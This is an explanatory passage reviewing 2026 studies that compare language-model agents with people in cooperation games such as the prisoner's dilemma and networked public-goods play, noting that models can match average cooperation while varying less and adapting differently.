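Learning agents have reproduced at least one pattern of human behavior. Perolat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sharing an on-screen commons often cooperated by dividing it into territories. In their own simulated orchard, the only armed agent also learned to hold a territory.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with people and finds the models mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, so a more cooperative model is further from equilibrium. This summary therefore doesn't give a general way to correct a model's score to predict how people would behave.

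Models can also fail to adjust to circumstances as people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with existing human data. People cooperated in 56 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and 29 percent when partners changed. Three of the models cooperated in more than 87 percent of rounds in both conditions, and the other two cooperated more when partners changed. The study is small, with 100 rounds per model in each condition.

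A larger comparison shows that LLM agents can match people's average cooperation while behaving differently. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which people on a network played with all their neighbours at once. Mutual cooperation paid 7, exploiting a cooperator paid 10 and everything else paid 0, so the game had greed but, strictly speaking, no fear. Of nine open models, they chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation was closest to that of people, so the later agreement in averages is less impressive.

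On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds and Llama agents in 29 percent. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both groups. But individual cooperation rates varied more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7 for the agents. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours' previous moves. A benchmark that used such models in place of human partners would expose the tested agent to too few of the habitual cooperators and defectors found among people.
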